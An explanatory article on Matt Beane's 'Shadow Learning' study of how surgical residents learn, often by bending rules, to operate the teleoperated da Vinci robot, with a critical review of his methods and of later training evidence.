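# Matt Beane's "Shadow Learning" Study of Robotic Surgery Training

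## What did Matt Beane study, and how?

In the study of work and organisations, shadow learning refers to connected practices that people use to build a skill when the approved ways of learning it fail. These practices go against norms or policy and take place out of view. Matt Beane, a management researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, coined the term after following surgical residents at American teaching hospitals as they tried to learn to operate with the da Vinci system, a four-armed robot made by Intuitive Surgical. Residents are qualified doctors in several years of supervised hospital training. Beane found that approved training gave most residents little practice on the robot, and that the few who became competent had bent the rules to do so.

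Beane did the research as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and published it as *Shadow Learning* (2018) in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, a journal of organisation research. He has since described it to engineers, to managers and in a TED talk, and some details differ from one account to the next.

### Learning to operate by hand

Surgeons learn mostly by operating. IEEE Spectrum's *Using Robots to Train the Surgeons of Tomorrow* traces this approach to William Halsted, who developed apprentice-style training at Johns Hopkins University in 1889. Surgeons describe it as "see one, do one, teach one," meaning that a resident watches a procedure, performs it, then teaches it to someone more junior. In practice, residents repeat procedures, but they still follow this order.

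In his TED talk, Beane (2018) followed a resident he called Kristen through an open prostate operation, in which surgeons work with their hands inside the patient through a large incision. Kristen and the team put the patient under, and she made an eight-inch cut in the lower abdomen and clamped it back. Only then did she have a nurse call the attending, the senior surgeon responsible for the operation and for teaching her. From then on, both surgeons mostly had their hands in the patient, with Kristen leading and the attending guiding. He let her do a little of the most delicate part, the dissection that spares the nerves, then left to do paperwork while she closed the wound. She let a junior resident who had been watching do the last line of sutures. The whole process took under two hours. Science Times' *surgical trainees still needed now robots assist surgeons* (2022) describes much the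 same sequence for routine operations: the resident helps to position and sedate the patient, often makes the incision, seals the bleeding vessels and sets the clamps, and then assists once the attending has scrubbed in.

Attendings had a practical reason to share the work in this way. Beane told the Daily Nexus, a student newspaper, that someone has to hold a large incision open while someone else operates. Most open procedures took "four hands and two people", he said in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020). Residents were also skilled. In a passage of the journal article, which *Surgical Robots Complicate Training Of New Residents* (McSherry, 2018) reproduced from a news report, Beane wrote that residents had years of practice in keeping a field sterile, suturing, making incisions and retracting (holding tissue out of the way), and could do all this fluently under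 pressure. So an attending who wanted to get through an open operation had to give a resident real work, and taught the resident in the process.

In 1991, Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argued that newcomers learn a trade as accepted members of the group that practices it, by doing easy, low-risk parts of the real work and then harder ones. Their theory, called legitimate peripheral participation, predicts that skill grows with participation, so an operation that can go ahead without the newcomer doesn't fit it easily.

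### The da Vinci system

The da Vinci system went on sale in 2001. Its arms hold long, thin instruments, which enter the body through several small holes, or ports. Communications of the ACM's *Surgical Robots Deliver Care More Precisely* says the largest cut is 6 to 8 centimetres, often less, compared with 15 to 20 or more for open surgery. The surgeon sits at a console, looks at a magnified three-dimensional picture of the inside of the patient, and moves hand controls to direct the instruments. The system scales each inch of hand movement down to a fraction of an inch and filters out the hand's natural tremor. However, the surgeon cannot feel the tissue, and the close-up view leaves out the wider surgical site.

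The surgeon controls the robot's every cut and movement in real time, and the robot carries out no step by itself. It changed who had to be present during surgery and where they sat. Beane has drawn lessons from the study for artificial intelligence at work, most fully in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020), a reprint of a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article, although the robot in the study made no surgical decisions.

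The console stands about 15 feet from the patient. The robot's arms hold the instruments and there is no large wound to keep open, so one surgeon can do most of the operation alone. Beane (2018) explained in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, an article for The Conversation, that this leaves two places for a resident. One is at the bedside, using a suction tool to clear smoke and fluid. The other is at a second console, if the hospital has one.

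This second arrangement is the dual console. The resident and the attending each have a console and can pass control of the instruments between them. The attending can take control back by tapping a touch screen. In Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015), Beane likened it to a driving-school car. One interviewee in Berkeley Science Review's *making the cut* (2020) called it a great tool for training, and safer than teaching laparoscopic surgery (keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments), in which the teacher has to give up control. In theory, the dual console could have made attendings more willing to let residents operate. Whether it did depends on how attendings used it, and finding that out required observing them in the operating room.

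### Watching at five hospitals, asking at thirteen

Beane's first study was an ethnography, in which a researcher observes and talks with people at work over a long period to build an account of how the work gets done. His lasted two years and covered five teaching hospitals, which were in the northeastern United States according to the news report in McSherry. He observed both robotic and open operations and interviewed the people who performed them. He also gathered material on nurses and on scrub technicians, who prepare patients and pass instruments, and he says in the TED talk that he spent a good deal of time hanging out with residents.

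Comparing robotic surgery with open surgery helps avoid blaming the robot for problems residents would have had anyway. For example, Beane noted in the Robohub article that residents' working week had fallen from 120 hours to 80, which alone had reduced the number of operations each resident took part in. Shorter weeks would reduce practice in both kinds of surgery. If residents still get plenty of practice in open surgery but very little at the robot's console, the hours limit cannot be the whole explanation.

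Open surgery is a good but incomplete control, because robotic surgery differs from it in using both a robot and small incisions. Laparoscopic surgery uses small incisions without a robot, so including it as a third group would have helped separate the effects of the two. The published abstract describes only a comparison of robotic with traditional open surgery. Surgeons also don't assign patients to the two methods at random, so the robotic cases may have been easier or harder to share with a learner for reasons unrelated to the console.

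For the second study, Beane interviewed attendings and residents at 13 other top-tier teaching hospitals around the country. In *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills*, an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Beane (2022) adds that he interviewed both residents whom the attendings considered high-performing and residents they considered average. The new hospitals let him check whether the pattern at the first five was local. He needed both groups of residents to see whether they learned differently. A researcher who interviewed only successful residents might credit their success to long evenings on the simulator, even if the less successful had put in the same evenings.

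The abstract calls the interview study "blinded" but does not specify who was unaware of what, so it is unclear how much the blinding protected against bias. Usually, the interviewer does not know which group each resident belongs to until the interviews are over. An interviewer who already suspects that star residents bend rules will tend to unintentionally press them harder on the point and read more into their answers. Residents can also be kept unaware of how their attendings have rated them, so that they don't shape their answers to fit the rating.

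### Publication, and the size of the fieldwork

The research first appeared as a chapter of Beane's 2017 MIT dissertation, *Operating in the shadows*. The dissertation's larger subject was "productive deviance", meaning practices that challenge norms and policies but that people tolerate because they get better results. Another chapter dealt with surgical teams who had to work with a badly maintained robot. The journal article appeared online in January 2018 and in print in March 2019, so other writers cite it under either year.

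Beane's accounts of how much he observed do not agree. The table sets out the main ones, along with his university's.

| Account | Hospitals | Amount of fieldwork |
|---|---|---|
| Robohub, 2015 | Five for observation, ten for interviews | Close to a thousand hours of robotic and open surgery |
| Beane in The Conversation, 2018 | Five for observation, 13 for interviews | "Hundreds" of robotic and open procedures |
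| UC Santa Barbara, 2020 | "Numerous" for observation, more than a dozen for interviews | Hundreds of procedures; "thousands of hours" of study |
| Beane in *IEEE Spectrum*, 2022 | Five for observation, 13 for interviews | 94 operations, 478 hours |

Some of the figures count operations, others count hours of surgery, and the university's "thousands of hours" may include every kind of research work. The only exact figures, from 2022, are 94 operations and 478 hours, or about five hours per operation. These totals still fall short of hundreds of operations or a thousand hours, and none of the accounts explains the gap.

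The reported length of the project also varies, from two years in the article's abstract to two and a half in the dissertation and the TED talk. In the *Harvard Business Review*, Beane wrote that he spent two years watching surgeons and residents at 18 top-rated hospitals. According to the abstract, however, he observed at five of those hospitals and conducted interviews at the other 13. That is a large difference for a reader who wants to know how much of the evidence is first-hand observation, perhaps larger than the one over hours.

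### How far the design can reach

Beane deliberately collected data only on the da Vinci system, and mainly on urology, the specialty that operates on the prostate, kidneys and bladder. He explained in 2015 that he chose them to find best practice, because hospitals used the da Vinci far more than any other surgical robot and urologists had worked with it longest and most. This was a sensible place to look for people who had solved the problem of learning, but it left the study with little direct evidence on other robots or on other specialties, where attendings may themselves have been new to the machine.

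The hospitals were mostly elite, though Beane's descriptions of them also vary (the five were "diverse" in 2015 and "top-rated" by 2019). A shortage of practice for residents at the best hospitals doesn't necessarily mean a worse shortage elsewhere. Beane reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that middle-tier hospitals put less pressure on surgeons to finish quickly, which made it more acceptable to hand control to a resident. An elite sample could therefore make the shortage look worse or better than it was across the country, and the study's design gives no way to tell which.

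In the interview study, residents were classed as competent or not based on the attendings' opinions. Attendings are well placed to judge, since they watch residents operate and are responsible for the result. But they also decide who gets console time, the time a person spends controlling the robot's instruments. A resident who makes a good early impression may get more console time, improve because of it, and then earn a high rating that seems to confirm the impression. A skill test scored by people who didn't know the residents, or a comparison of patient outcomes, would have helped to check the attendings' ratings independently.

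Ethnography is good for learning how something happens. An observer can see an attending take back control, see what the resident does next, and ask both of them about it afterwards. The method especially suits conduct that people keep quiet about, and by Beane's account nobody at these hospitals discussed the rule-bending openly. A questionnaire asking residents whether they had operated with less supervision than policy required would probably have got few frank replies. But the findings depend heavily on one observer, who decides where to stand and what to write down, and whose presence may make people behave better than usual.

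Beane picked the eighteen hospitals for their standing and experience, and his statement that "only a minority" of residents came to competence describes the people he met there. His ethnography is enough to show that the pattern existed in more than one place and to trace how it worked, but it can't supply a national rate. Estimating how many American residents finished training without adequate robotic skill would require a random sample of programmes, or records of who did what in operations across the country.

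## Why did most residents get little practice on the robot, and how did a few learn anyway?

Residents got little practice on the robot mainly because attendings could operate without them. Beane told UC Santa Barbara in 2020 that with the robot, "the trainee was optional." Letting a resident operate became a favour from the attending, and it somewhat disadvantaged the patient.

### From assistant to spectator

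In theory, the attending could let the resident control one of the robot's four arms, but Beane wrote in his 2022 *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Today's Robotic Surgery Turns Surgical Trainees Into Spectators*, that this never happens in practice. So the attending either gives the resident control of the whole robot or keeps it.

Letting a resident take the controls slows the operation down. In the Robohub article, Beane described watching an expert remove potentially cancerous lymph nodes in ten minutes and, on another day, a resident struggle with the same task for forty. The patient spends that extra half hour under anaesthetic, and Beane wrote in *Spectrum* that the risk rises "nonlinearly" with time under anaesthesia, presumably meaning that each extra minute adds more risk than the last.

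The attending is also responsible for any mistake. In the TED talk, Beane described an attending who knows that Kristen needs practice and wants to give her control, but puts his patient first. His choice is hard to fault, because a slow resident is worse for his patient, and the people who benefit from her practice are those she will operate on years later, perhaps at another hospital.

A slow resident also prolongs an open operation, but there the attending needs her help, so he accepts the delay. With the robot, he can operate without her, and he still has all his reasons for keeping control.

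Residents also lost some of the easier work at the start of an operation, such as making the incision. In robotic surgery, the team has to dock the robot by placing ports in the patient's abdomen and positioning the arms. Beane considers docking and the end of the operation the most dangerous times, and in his account of Kristen's operation the attending leads the docking. He added in *Spectrum* that residents in laparoscopic surgery still did much of the preliminary work and the closing. If so, residents lost this work more because of the robot than because of the small incisions, though Beane gave no figures for laparoscopic operations.

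The resident was left to suction smoke and fluid at the bedside or watch from a second console. Most often, Beane wrote in 2015, residents watched on television screens in the operating room. A chief of urology told him, "Watching movies does not make you an actor." Suctioning is useful work, but it gives no practice with the console's controls.

### Losing control at the console

Even when residents did get control, attendings often "helicopter taught," in Beane's words, giving frequent and very public feedback and periodically taking the robot back.

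In open surgery, an attending can correct a resident while she keeps working on the same problem. He can guide her hand, or take over a difficult cut while she holds the tissue aside. In robotic surgery, he taps a touch screen and she loses control of all the instruments. Unless he can talk her through the difficulty, correcting her means interrupting her practice.

An attending is most likely to step in when a resident has just made an error or is about to make one, so residents seldom get to correct their own errors. Beane regards recovering from errors as one of the most important things a surgeon learns. His example is a surgeon who nicks a small blood vessel, quickly seals it and moves on. If the attending takes control at the nick, the resident may learn to avoid it next time but gets no practice at sealing the vessel.

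Beane reported in 2015 that Intuitive's dual console did not notably increase residents' console time at his sites. It made handing over control safer, but it didn't make residents any faster, and it made it very easy for the attending surgeon to take control back.

### How much practice residents lost

Beane estimated that residents got ten to twenty times less practice in robotic surgery than in open surgery. He gave this figure for his own sites in 2015 and repeated it to his university and to the news site Axios (*AI unready*, 2019). The published abstract of *Shadow Learning* doesn't say how much less practice residents got.

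His best-known example comes from the *Harvard Business Review* article, where Beane wrote that Kristen would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic operation, or about 6 per cent of the time. The figure illustrates a typical case and is not a measurement.

Kristen's 15 minutes of practice were one-sixteenth of the robotic operation, but the estimate of a ten- to twentyfold loss compares robotic practice with open practice. Her open operation in the same article ran from 6:30 to 8:15, so it gave her at most 105 minutes of practice, seven times what she got on the robot. Her example supports a sixteenfold loss only if one compares shares of an operation and assumes that she operated throughout the open one. Beane called the estimate a reduction in the time residents spent doing surgery but didn't explain how he counted that time. Even a sevenfold loss would be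 serious, because a resident would need seven robotic operations to get as much practice as one open operation had given her.

Training outside the operating room did not make up for the lack of practice in it. When Beane last checked, about a year before the *Spectrum* article, most hospitals required only around four hours a year on simulators. They had also added robotic surgery to the curriculum without making enough time for it. Residents had to learn both open and robotic methods and often mastered neither, a problem Beane calls "methodological overload." This would have held them back even if their attending had given them plenty of time on the robot. Most still finished their training with permission to use the robot, though Beane told Axios that they were "not practiced."

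### Premature specialization

Only a "small minority" of residents, as Beane put it in his TED talk, became competent on the robot. Some of them had begun concentrating on robotics in medical school or even earlier, by finding research projects or mentors who could get them access to a robot. To make time for this, they neglected other subjects or their personal lives.

The head start could be large. Admired Leadership's *The Skill Code* (2024), a summary of Beane's book of the same name, quotes an attending who thought a first-year resident was "better than most chiefs," who are residents in their sixth year. He noted that she had spent one to two years in a hospital's robot lab. A resident like her has already worked through much of her early clumsiness, so an attending who hands her the console loses less time and takes less risk than he would with a beginner.

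The early specialist's weakness is likely to show when a surgeon accidentally cuts a vein during a robotic operation, or cuts into a tumour so that cancerous cells leak out. The team then has to undock the robot quickly, open the patient up and fix the problem by hand, which takes the general surgical training she has cut short. Such accidents are more common than failures of the robot itself, which according to Beane hardly ever force surgeons to abandon it.

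Beane wrote that his data "strongly suggest" these residents will not be adequately prepared for it. He described no case in which one of them failed in such an emergency. His warning is a reasonable inference from how they spent their time, and how strong it is depends on how much open surgery they still did during residency, which lasts at least five years.

### Abstract rehearsal

Residents could also practise away from the patient, on simulators and with recordings. One told Beane that he had watched a one-hour video of a procedure perhaps 200 times. He would have needed 800 robotic operations, at 15 minutes on the console each, to get the same number of hours.

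Simulators were harder to access than videos. The software often ran only on the real console, so residents had to wait until the operating room was empty, usually in the evening. A few elite institutions had simulation centres, but these were often some distance from the hospital. At most institutions, Beane wrote in 2015, residents gave up sleep or time with family to use simulators. Some successful residents also avoided duties such as patient rounds and lectures, according to UC Santa Barbara's *The Code to Building Skills in Our Modern Workplace* (2024).

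The simulator taught residents to handle the robot's controls fluently. This skill was only basic, but it could impress an attending enough to get residents more console time in live operations.

Watching recordings and practicing on simulators taught residents little about handling errors. Surgeons often made recordings public because they showed a procedure done particularly well, so nothing went wrong in them. Some attendings told Beane that simulators had too few examples of how errors happen and compound. A resident could spend hundreds of hours on both and still have little practice recovering from a mistake.

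Attendings and residents disagreed about whether the videos helped. In the 2024 account, a mentor dismisses them with the same remark about movies and actors that the chief of urology had made. Beane used the remark in 2015 to explain why residents learned little by watching in the operating room, but in 2024 he quoted it as an objection that his data contradicted. The two positions are compatible if it matters how residents watch. A resident watching a live operation sees each step once, at the attending's pace, but can stop a recording and replay a step until it makes sense. Beane credits only "certain video-review practices" with greatly improving learning.

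Beane also argues that these practices were necessary, given how little residents could take part in live operations. This is harder to establish, because the residents who watched the most video may also have had the most console time or determination, and he cannot fully separate these causes using interviews and observations.

### Undersupervised struggle

Simulators and videos could not replace live operations, so successful residents looked for situations in which an attending would let them operate. They then worked near the limit of their ability with little expert supervision, often against hospital policy.

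Some residents worked under "superstar" surgeons who were officially in charge of several operations at once. The surgeon came in for the trickiest part of each operation and left the resident to do much of the rest. In effect, these surgeons needed a second surgeon, as attendings had in open surgery.

Some urology residents instead rotated into departments whose attendings were less proficient with the robot. There they benefited from the reputation of the experts who had trained them. The attendings were more willing to let them operate and sometimes asked for their advice. The attendings were also less able to notice when the residents' work fell short.

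Residents told Beane that they were often tense and nervous in these situations. He attributes their learning to the struggle itself, since they had to get themselves out of difficulty instead of watching someone else do it. That is plausible, but they also spent more time operating, and it is hard to say how much each factor contributed to their improvement.

An attending who cannot spot poor robotic technique gives the resident more freedom but also puts the patient at greater risk. Beane's accounts differ on how much protection patients still had. In the TED talk, he said that successful residents made sure an expert was nearby to offer pointers and prevent catastrophe. In *AI is No Match for This Ancient Skill-Building Strategy*, a 2024 article about his book, he wrote of a resident who operated with "limited or no supervision." The TED version also fits the rotations poorly, because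 the attending nearby was less skilled with the robot than the residents' usual teachers.

### How one practice led to another

Beane wrote in *Spectrum* that residents succeeded for "one of three reasons," as if the practices were separate. In his paper's abstract, he wrote that the practices were interconnected and that successful trainees engaged extensively in all three. The second account better explains how a small early advantage could grow. A student who has spent time in a robot lab knows which videos to study and gets more out of the simulator. She handles the controls well in her first operations, so the attending leaves her at the console for longer. As she improves, attendings become more willing to leave her alone with harder work.

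In the 2024 article, Beane compared Kristen with Beth, a resident at the same hospital. They had the same attending, similar patients and the same formal training in robotic surgery, yet the attending let Beth operate for between ten and fifty times as long. In a four-hour operation, Beth could have fifty times as long only if Kristen had under five minutes at the console. The comparison shows that the robot alone did not determine how much practice residents got, because the same attending was willing to share the robot with a resident he trusted. It cannot show how much of Beth's advantage came from shadow learning and how much from talent or a good first impression.

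Some of that advantage probably came from console time that Beth's peers would otherwise have had. A hospital performs a limited number of robotic operations, and when an attending can choose which resident uses the console, he has good reason to pick the one who will be quickest. The others then fall further behind and seem riskier to choose next time. But Beth's peers lost less time than she gained, because some of her extra minutes came from time the attending would otherwise have spent operating himself. Kristen would not have had those minutes in any case.

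Secrecy made it harder for the other residents to catch up. Beane asked readers of the *Harvard Business Review* to imagine a resident telling people that he sought out the least skilled attendings. Nobody could teach that method openly. A struggling resident might see that Beth was good but never find out how she had learned.

Beane's accounts differ on how much the successful residents risked. In the abstract, he wrote that shadow learning was "neither punished nor forbidden," although residents were operating with less supervision than policy required. In the *Harvard Business Review*, he warned that shadow learners could lose status and opportunities to practise, and in his TED talk he said residents risked being fired. Perhaps hospitals tolerated the practices as long as they stayed out of view and produced good surgeons, but might have punished a resident who drew attention to them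 or harmed a patient.

### Costs to patients and to the profession

Beane saw that residents had little to do in robotic operations, and residents told him how some of them got around this. In *Spectrum*, he went further and stated that residents were starting their first jobs without the necessary experience, which raises the question of how their patients fare. But he also cited a review of 50 randomized trials in which robotic surgery was slightly slower than conventional and laparoscopic surgery, with comparable results.

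Beane called it "something of a miracle" that the results were not worse. He suggested that senior surgeons' good results may offset those of inexperienced colleagues, or that new surgeons may be learning on their first patients. The lost practice may also matter less than he thinks, at least for routine operations. The trials can't show which explanation is right unless they include enough newly qualified surgeons. Beane also didn't report how many injuries occurred under undersupervised residents, so his evidence shows that patients had less protection but not how many were harmed.

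Beane wrote in the abstract that shadow learning contributed to outcomes including hyperspecialization and a falling supply of experts relative to demand. Demand was growing. UC Santa Barbara cited an estimate of more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in the United States in 2017, up 73 per cent from 2012. The claim about supply is less certain, because it rests on how few residents became competent at the hospitals Beane studied. Surgeons who leave residency without enough practice may still become experts in their first years of work. That would ease the shortage, but their early patients would face the risk that attendings were trying to avoid when they kept control of the robot.

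## Does later evidence from surgical training support the findings?

Later studies mostly support Beane's finding that residents get little practice on the robot, at least in their first years of training. Senior residents sometimes get much more. At one American hospital, the robot's logs show that senior residents do more than half of a typical operation. None of these studies examined whether competent residents had become competent through shadow learning.

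Counts of operations, console time, tests of skill and patients' results measure different things, and most of the research covers only the first two. A resident can be present at a hundred robotic operations without touching the controls. She can also spend hours at the console and still operate poorly. Even then, her patients may come to no harm because the attending steps in.

### Early surveys and the work at UCSF

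Urology residents in Canada answered surveys about robotic surgery in 2011 and five years later. *Evolving attitudes toward robotic surgery among Canadian urology residents* reports the second survey, which 61 of the country's 157 urology residents answered. Of these, 77 per cent had been involved in at least one robotic operation, up from 52 per cent in 2011. But most had been involved in fewer than ten, and their console experience remained limited. Canada had adopted the robot more slowly than the United States, so a lack of robots probably explains part of this limited experience.

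Farivar, Flannagan and Leitman (2015) surveyed American general surgery residents and found that 63 per cent had taken part in a robotic operation, but only 18 per cent had used the console to operate.

Courtney Green and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, raised concerns similar to Beane's from within medical education. Their 2018 paper, *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?*, does not cite him, but they too argued that the robot makes surgeons less dependent on residents. They also explained why watching is a poor substitute for operating. In open surgery, a resident stands close enough to see how the attending places each finger, but in robotic surgery she sees the instruments move on a screen without seeing the hand and foot movements that control them. Magnification can also push one or two of the robot's arms out of view.

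Green, Mahuron and colleagues interviewed 24 robotic surgeons at a national conference for a second article, *Integrating Robotic Technology Into Resident Training* (2019). The difficulty these surgeons raised most consistently was that attendings were still learning to use the robot themselves. If this is why attendings keep the console, residents should get more practice as attendings gain experience, but that experience won't help much if attendings keep the console because they can operate alone.

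Beane mainly studied urologists, who had used the robot longest, so their inexperience with it probably explains little of what he saw. Inexperience may matter more in general surgery, which adopted the robot later. In *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, a survey of 735 Italian trainees and young attendings, 46 per cent of respondents in general surgery said experienced surgeons did not teach them adequately, compared with 14 per cent in urology.

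The surgeons Green and colleagues interviewed liked the dual console, partly because it let them hand over some of the robot's arms and keep control of the rest. Beane wrote that attendings never do this in practice, and the interviews don't show how often these surgeons did. Another surgeon, replying online, valued being able to "immediately take over when they're about to screw up," which is exactly what Beane had objected to.

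### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

For *Exploring needs, prevalence and experience with robotic-assisted surgery training among residents* (2025), Zwakman, Trippenzee and colleagues invited all 488 surgical residents in the Netherlands to complete a questionnaire between October 2023 and January 2024. Of the 148 who did, 86 per cent had never been the first console surgeon in an operation, and 70 per cent had never been the second. A lack of robots explains only part of this. Three-quarters of the respondents worked at a hospital that had a robot, and the survey's totals imply that at least four-fifths of them had never been first console surgeon.

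Zwakman and colleagues also held group interviews with 20 residents in surgery, urology and gynaecology. Some said that only attendings or fellows (surgeons in further training after residency) could use the robot. A urology resident said that one centre performed all the robotic prostate removals in a region and, to ensure quality, allowed no residents to be present. Others doubted that a dual console would help, because the attending could easily take back control.

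Saunders, Green and colleagues (2026) surveyed residents in northern England between September and November 2025 for *Robotic Surgical Training in the Northern Deanery*. A deanery is a regional body that organises doctors' training. All 60 respondents had worked at a hospital trust with a robot within the previous three years. On average, they had observed 21 robotic operations, assisted at the bedside in 25 and performed at least part of four from the console. The median for console operations was zero, so at least half had never operated from the console.

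| Year of surgical training | Observed (mean) | Assisted at bedside (mean) | Performed at least partly from console (mean) | Performed at least partly from console (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–4 | 16 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–6 | 25 | 26 | 6 | 0 |
| 7–8 | 28 | 34 | 12 | 2.5 |

The averages for the final two years come from only eight people. One resident in the survey had operated from the console in 40 cases, roughly a sixth of the total for all 60 residents. Console practice was very unequal, as it was at the hospitals Beane studied. But the survey can't show whether that resident had bent rules or worked somewhere with more robots.

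Both surveys fit part of Beane's account of how residents practised. A Dutch resident could train only in the evening, at the weekend or during a shift when nobody was using the robot, and an English resident had to wait for night shifts to use the simulator. About 19 per cent of the Dutch residents had first encountered robotic surgery before residency, for example as researchers, much as Beane's early specialists had. The published results don't show whether this early exposure led to more console time, and neither survey covers operating with less supervision than policy required.

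American residents may get more practice. *Current Barriers in Robotic Surgery Training for General Surgery Residents* covered 80 residents in their third year or later at nine academic centres. About 31 per cent said they mainly assisted at the bedside, and another 31 per cent said they usually split their time between the bedside and the console. Even so, 43 per cent were dissatisfied with their robotic experience.

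### Measurements from the robot

Residents may underestimate how much they operate. In *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024) compared residents' estimates with software records at a community training programme in Cincinnati. Surgeons there log in at the console, and Intuitive's software reports how long each one operated. Thirteen residents filled in 66 reports on dual-console operations between January and June 2022. Their median estimate was that they had done 26 to 50 per cent of the operation, but the median according to the software was 51 to 75 per cent.

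This is far more than the roughly 6 per cent that Kristen got in Beane's example. It shows that attendings can share the robot in routine work, even though they could operate without the resident. It also fits Beane's remark that surgeons outside the elite hospitals are under less pressure to finish quickly.

The result applies mainly to senior residents doing simpler operations. Senior residents filled in 58 of the 66 reports, and 28 reports were of inguinal hernia repairs. Junior residents filled in only seven, and the median share of the operation they performed was 0 to 25 per cent. Residents did not have to report every case and may have skipped some in which they did little. A slow resident also takes up a larger share of the time than of the work. But the software could not easily measure operations in which a resident and an attending took turns at one console, so residents probably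 operated more often than the reports show.

Clanahan, Yee and Awad used a stricter measure, active control time, which counts only the time a surgeon spends manipulating the system. Lazar and Ferzli (2024), in *Is the robotic revolution stunting surgical skills?*, cite their finding that final-year residents did 60 per cent of a standard operation and 35 per cent of a complex one, while fellows did 74 and 47 per cent.

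Lazar and Ferzli, two surgeons at New York University, consider this too little. They point out that this share of complex operations would not meet the standard for "procedural proficiency" that a working group of robotic surgeons recommended in *Structured Resident Training in Robotic Surgery* (Porterfield, Podolsky and colleagues, 2024). Final-year residents can therefore have ten times Kristen's share of a standard operation and still finish without enough practice in difficult ones.

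### Skill and patients' results

None of these studies tested a cross-section of residents as they finished training, which would be the most direct check on Beane's claim that only a minority become competent. The robot's logs might help with such a test. In *Objective performance indicators during robotic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass distinguish experienced from trainee surgeons*, attendings were active at the console for 79 per cent of the time it took to create the stomach pouch, compared with 56 per cent for trainees. But a difference between experts and learners doesn't show how good a resident has to be to operate safely alone.

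There is more evidence on patient outcomes. Joseph Wagner, a urologist at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, and his colleagues compared robotic prostate removals with and without resident involvement. In their commentary on the study, *Impact of Urology Resident Involvement on Intraoperative, Long-Term Oncologic and Functional Outcomes*, Wagner, Baber and colleagues report similar rates of surgical complications and of cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. In the long term, the two groups also had equivalent sexual function, continence and rates of biochemical recurrence, a rise in a blood marker that suggests the cancer has returned.

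Residents took a larger part in these operations over the years, and their involvement eventually added 60 minutes, or 39 per cent, to each one. Wagner takes this as a sign that they did a significant part of the surgery. The added time also confirms that teaching on the robot is slow. If the extra hour did patients no measurable harm, attendings have less reason to refuse it. However, the long-term results must come mostly from patients treated earlier, when residents were doing less.

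Wagner was present throughout these operations and performed any critical step he thought the resident could not. His results therefore support teaching under close supervision, but don't show whether Beane's undersupervised residents operated safely. They also don't cover the patients residents operate on after qualifying, who are most at risk if training has failed.

*How Should Risk Be Communicated to Patients When Developing Resident Surgeon Robotic Skills?* (Bobel and Cleary, 2023) cites evidence from surgery in general that resident participation does not worsen patients' outcomes and may lower mortality. Cleary has received speaking fees from Intuitive.

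### Separating the robot from other causes

Lazar and Ferzli argue that robotics worsens an existing problem. They write that residents were already finishing their training unprepared, and one study found that residents operated independently less than 4 per cent of the time. American general surgery residents must complete at least 850 operations, 175 of them laparoscopic. Adding robotic surgery without lengthening the training leaves less time for open and laparoscopic work.

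The size of the reduction depends on how many robotic operations a resident needs. Lazar and Ferzli say experienced laparoscopic surgeons need around 50, or 6 per cent of 850, but they suspect that residents need many more. They also cite research in which laparoscopic practice improved people's robotic skills, while starting on the robot made them worse at laparoscopic tasks. This gives some support to Beane's warning about premature specialization, although he worried mainly about emergencies that require open surgery.

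These effects are hard to separate from those of shorter working hours, because residents' hours fell around the time hospitals were adopting the robot. A survey that counts only robotic operations can't show how much practice the same residents would have had without the robot.

Beane's comparison with open surgery at the same hospitals deals with this better than the later surveys do. Comparing one programme before and after it buys a robot would also help, if its hours and staffing stay about the same. Green and colleagues cite a gynaecology programme where residents had significantly fewer procedures available after the robot arrived.

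### Watching as a way to learn

Some surgeons think residents can learn more from watching robotic surgery than Beane's account suggests. Van den Eynde, Melly and colleagues (2020), in *Robotic Cardiac Surgery*, cite his article and accept that residents may get less hands-on practice. But they argue that residents won't necessarily learn less, because residents can see the operation in much more detail than through an opened breastbone.

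Jakob Durden, a resident at the University of Colorado, made a similar point in *Residents Build Robotic Surgery Skills in Intensive Hands-On Course* (Glasgow, 2026). He said a teacher can point to the exact spot on a shared screen, whereas in open surgery "you can't put your skull where their skull is."

Durden was describing guidance he received while using the console himself. A shared view helps a resident who can act on what the teacher points out. A resident who is only watching can also learn anatomy from it, but it still doesn't show the hand movements that Green and her colleagues were concerned about. Recordings have a similar limit. One of the Dutch residents found reviewing her own operations surprisingly educational, but residents can only do this after they have operated.

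### "Shadow learning" in medical writing

Anthony Costello, a surgeon at Royal Melbourne Hospital, used Beane's term in a different sense. In the opinion article *Junior surgeons must be trained for robotics revolution*, Costello (2023) wrote that attendings who are still learning the robot are uncomfortable handing over the controls, so the trainee "shadow learns" by observation. Beane used the term for what residents do because observation has failed to teach them.

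The mistake is easy to make, since "shadowing" a doctor ordinarily means following and watching one. But it makes the term mean a lack of practice, when Beane used it for a way of getting practice by bending the rules. Costello's explanation also differs from Beane's, since the attendings in Beane's study were often experts. Surgical trainees in Australia faced a further problem because they worked only in public hospitals, few of which had robots.

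### Requirements and remedies

American training bodies require less in robotics than in older techniques. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME, 2026) says that general surgery programmes must give residents experience of open, minimally invasive and endoscopic surgery, but only that they "should" provide access to emerging technologies. Its section on operative experience sets no required number of robotic operations, though the council publishes minimums for particular categories separately.

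The *American Board of Surgery Statement on Assessment and Robotic Surgery* (2020) describes robotics as an "enabling technology" rather than a separate discipline. The board includes the principles of robotic surgery in its core curriculum. It requires certificates in laparoscopic and endoscopic skills from residents who apply in their fourth year to take its qualifying exam.

With no national requirement, individual programmes have written their own curricula. Stanford Medicine's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025) describes a curriculum in which residents must complete a set of tasks before they sit at the console. Its director wanted the process to be fair and transparent, and wanted attendings to feel confident handing over more of their operations. The required tasks could make access depend less on a good first impression. UCSF's curriculum (2025), by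 contrast, still leaves a resident's turn at the console to the attending's discretion.

Residents can get little console practice even when their curriculum requires it. Northern England's programme, which began in 2023, requires residents to complete online modules, simulation and at least ten operations at the bedside, then at least 20 as the main console surgeon. Yet residents in their last two years had done part or all of the work from the console in a median of only 2.5 operations. The programme may have started too late to affect their training.

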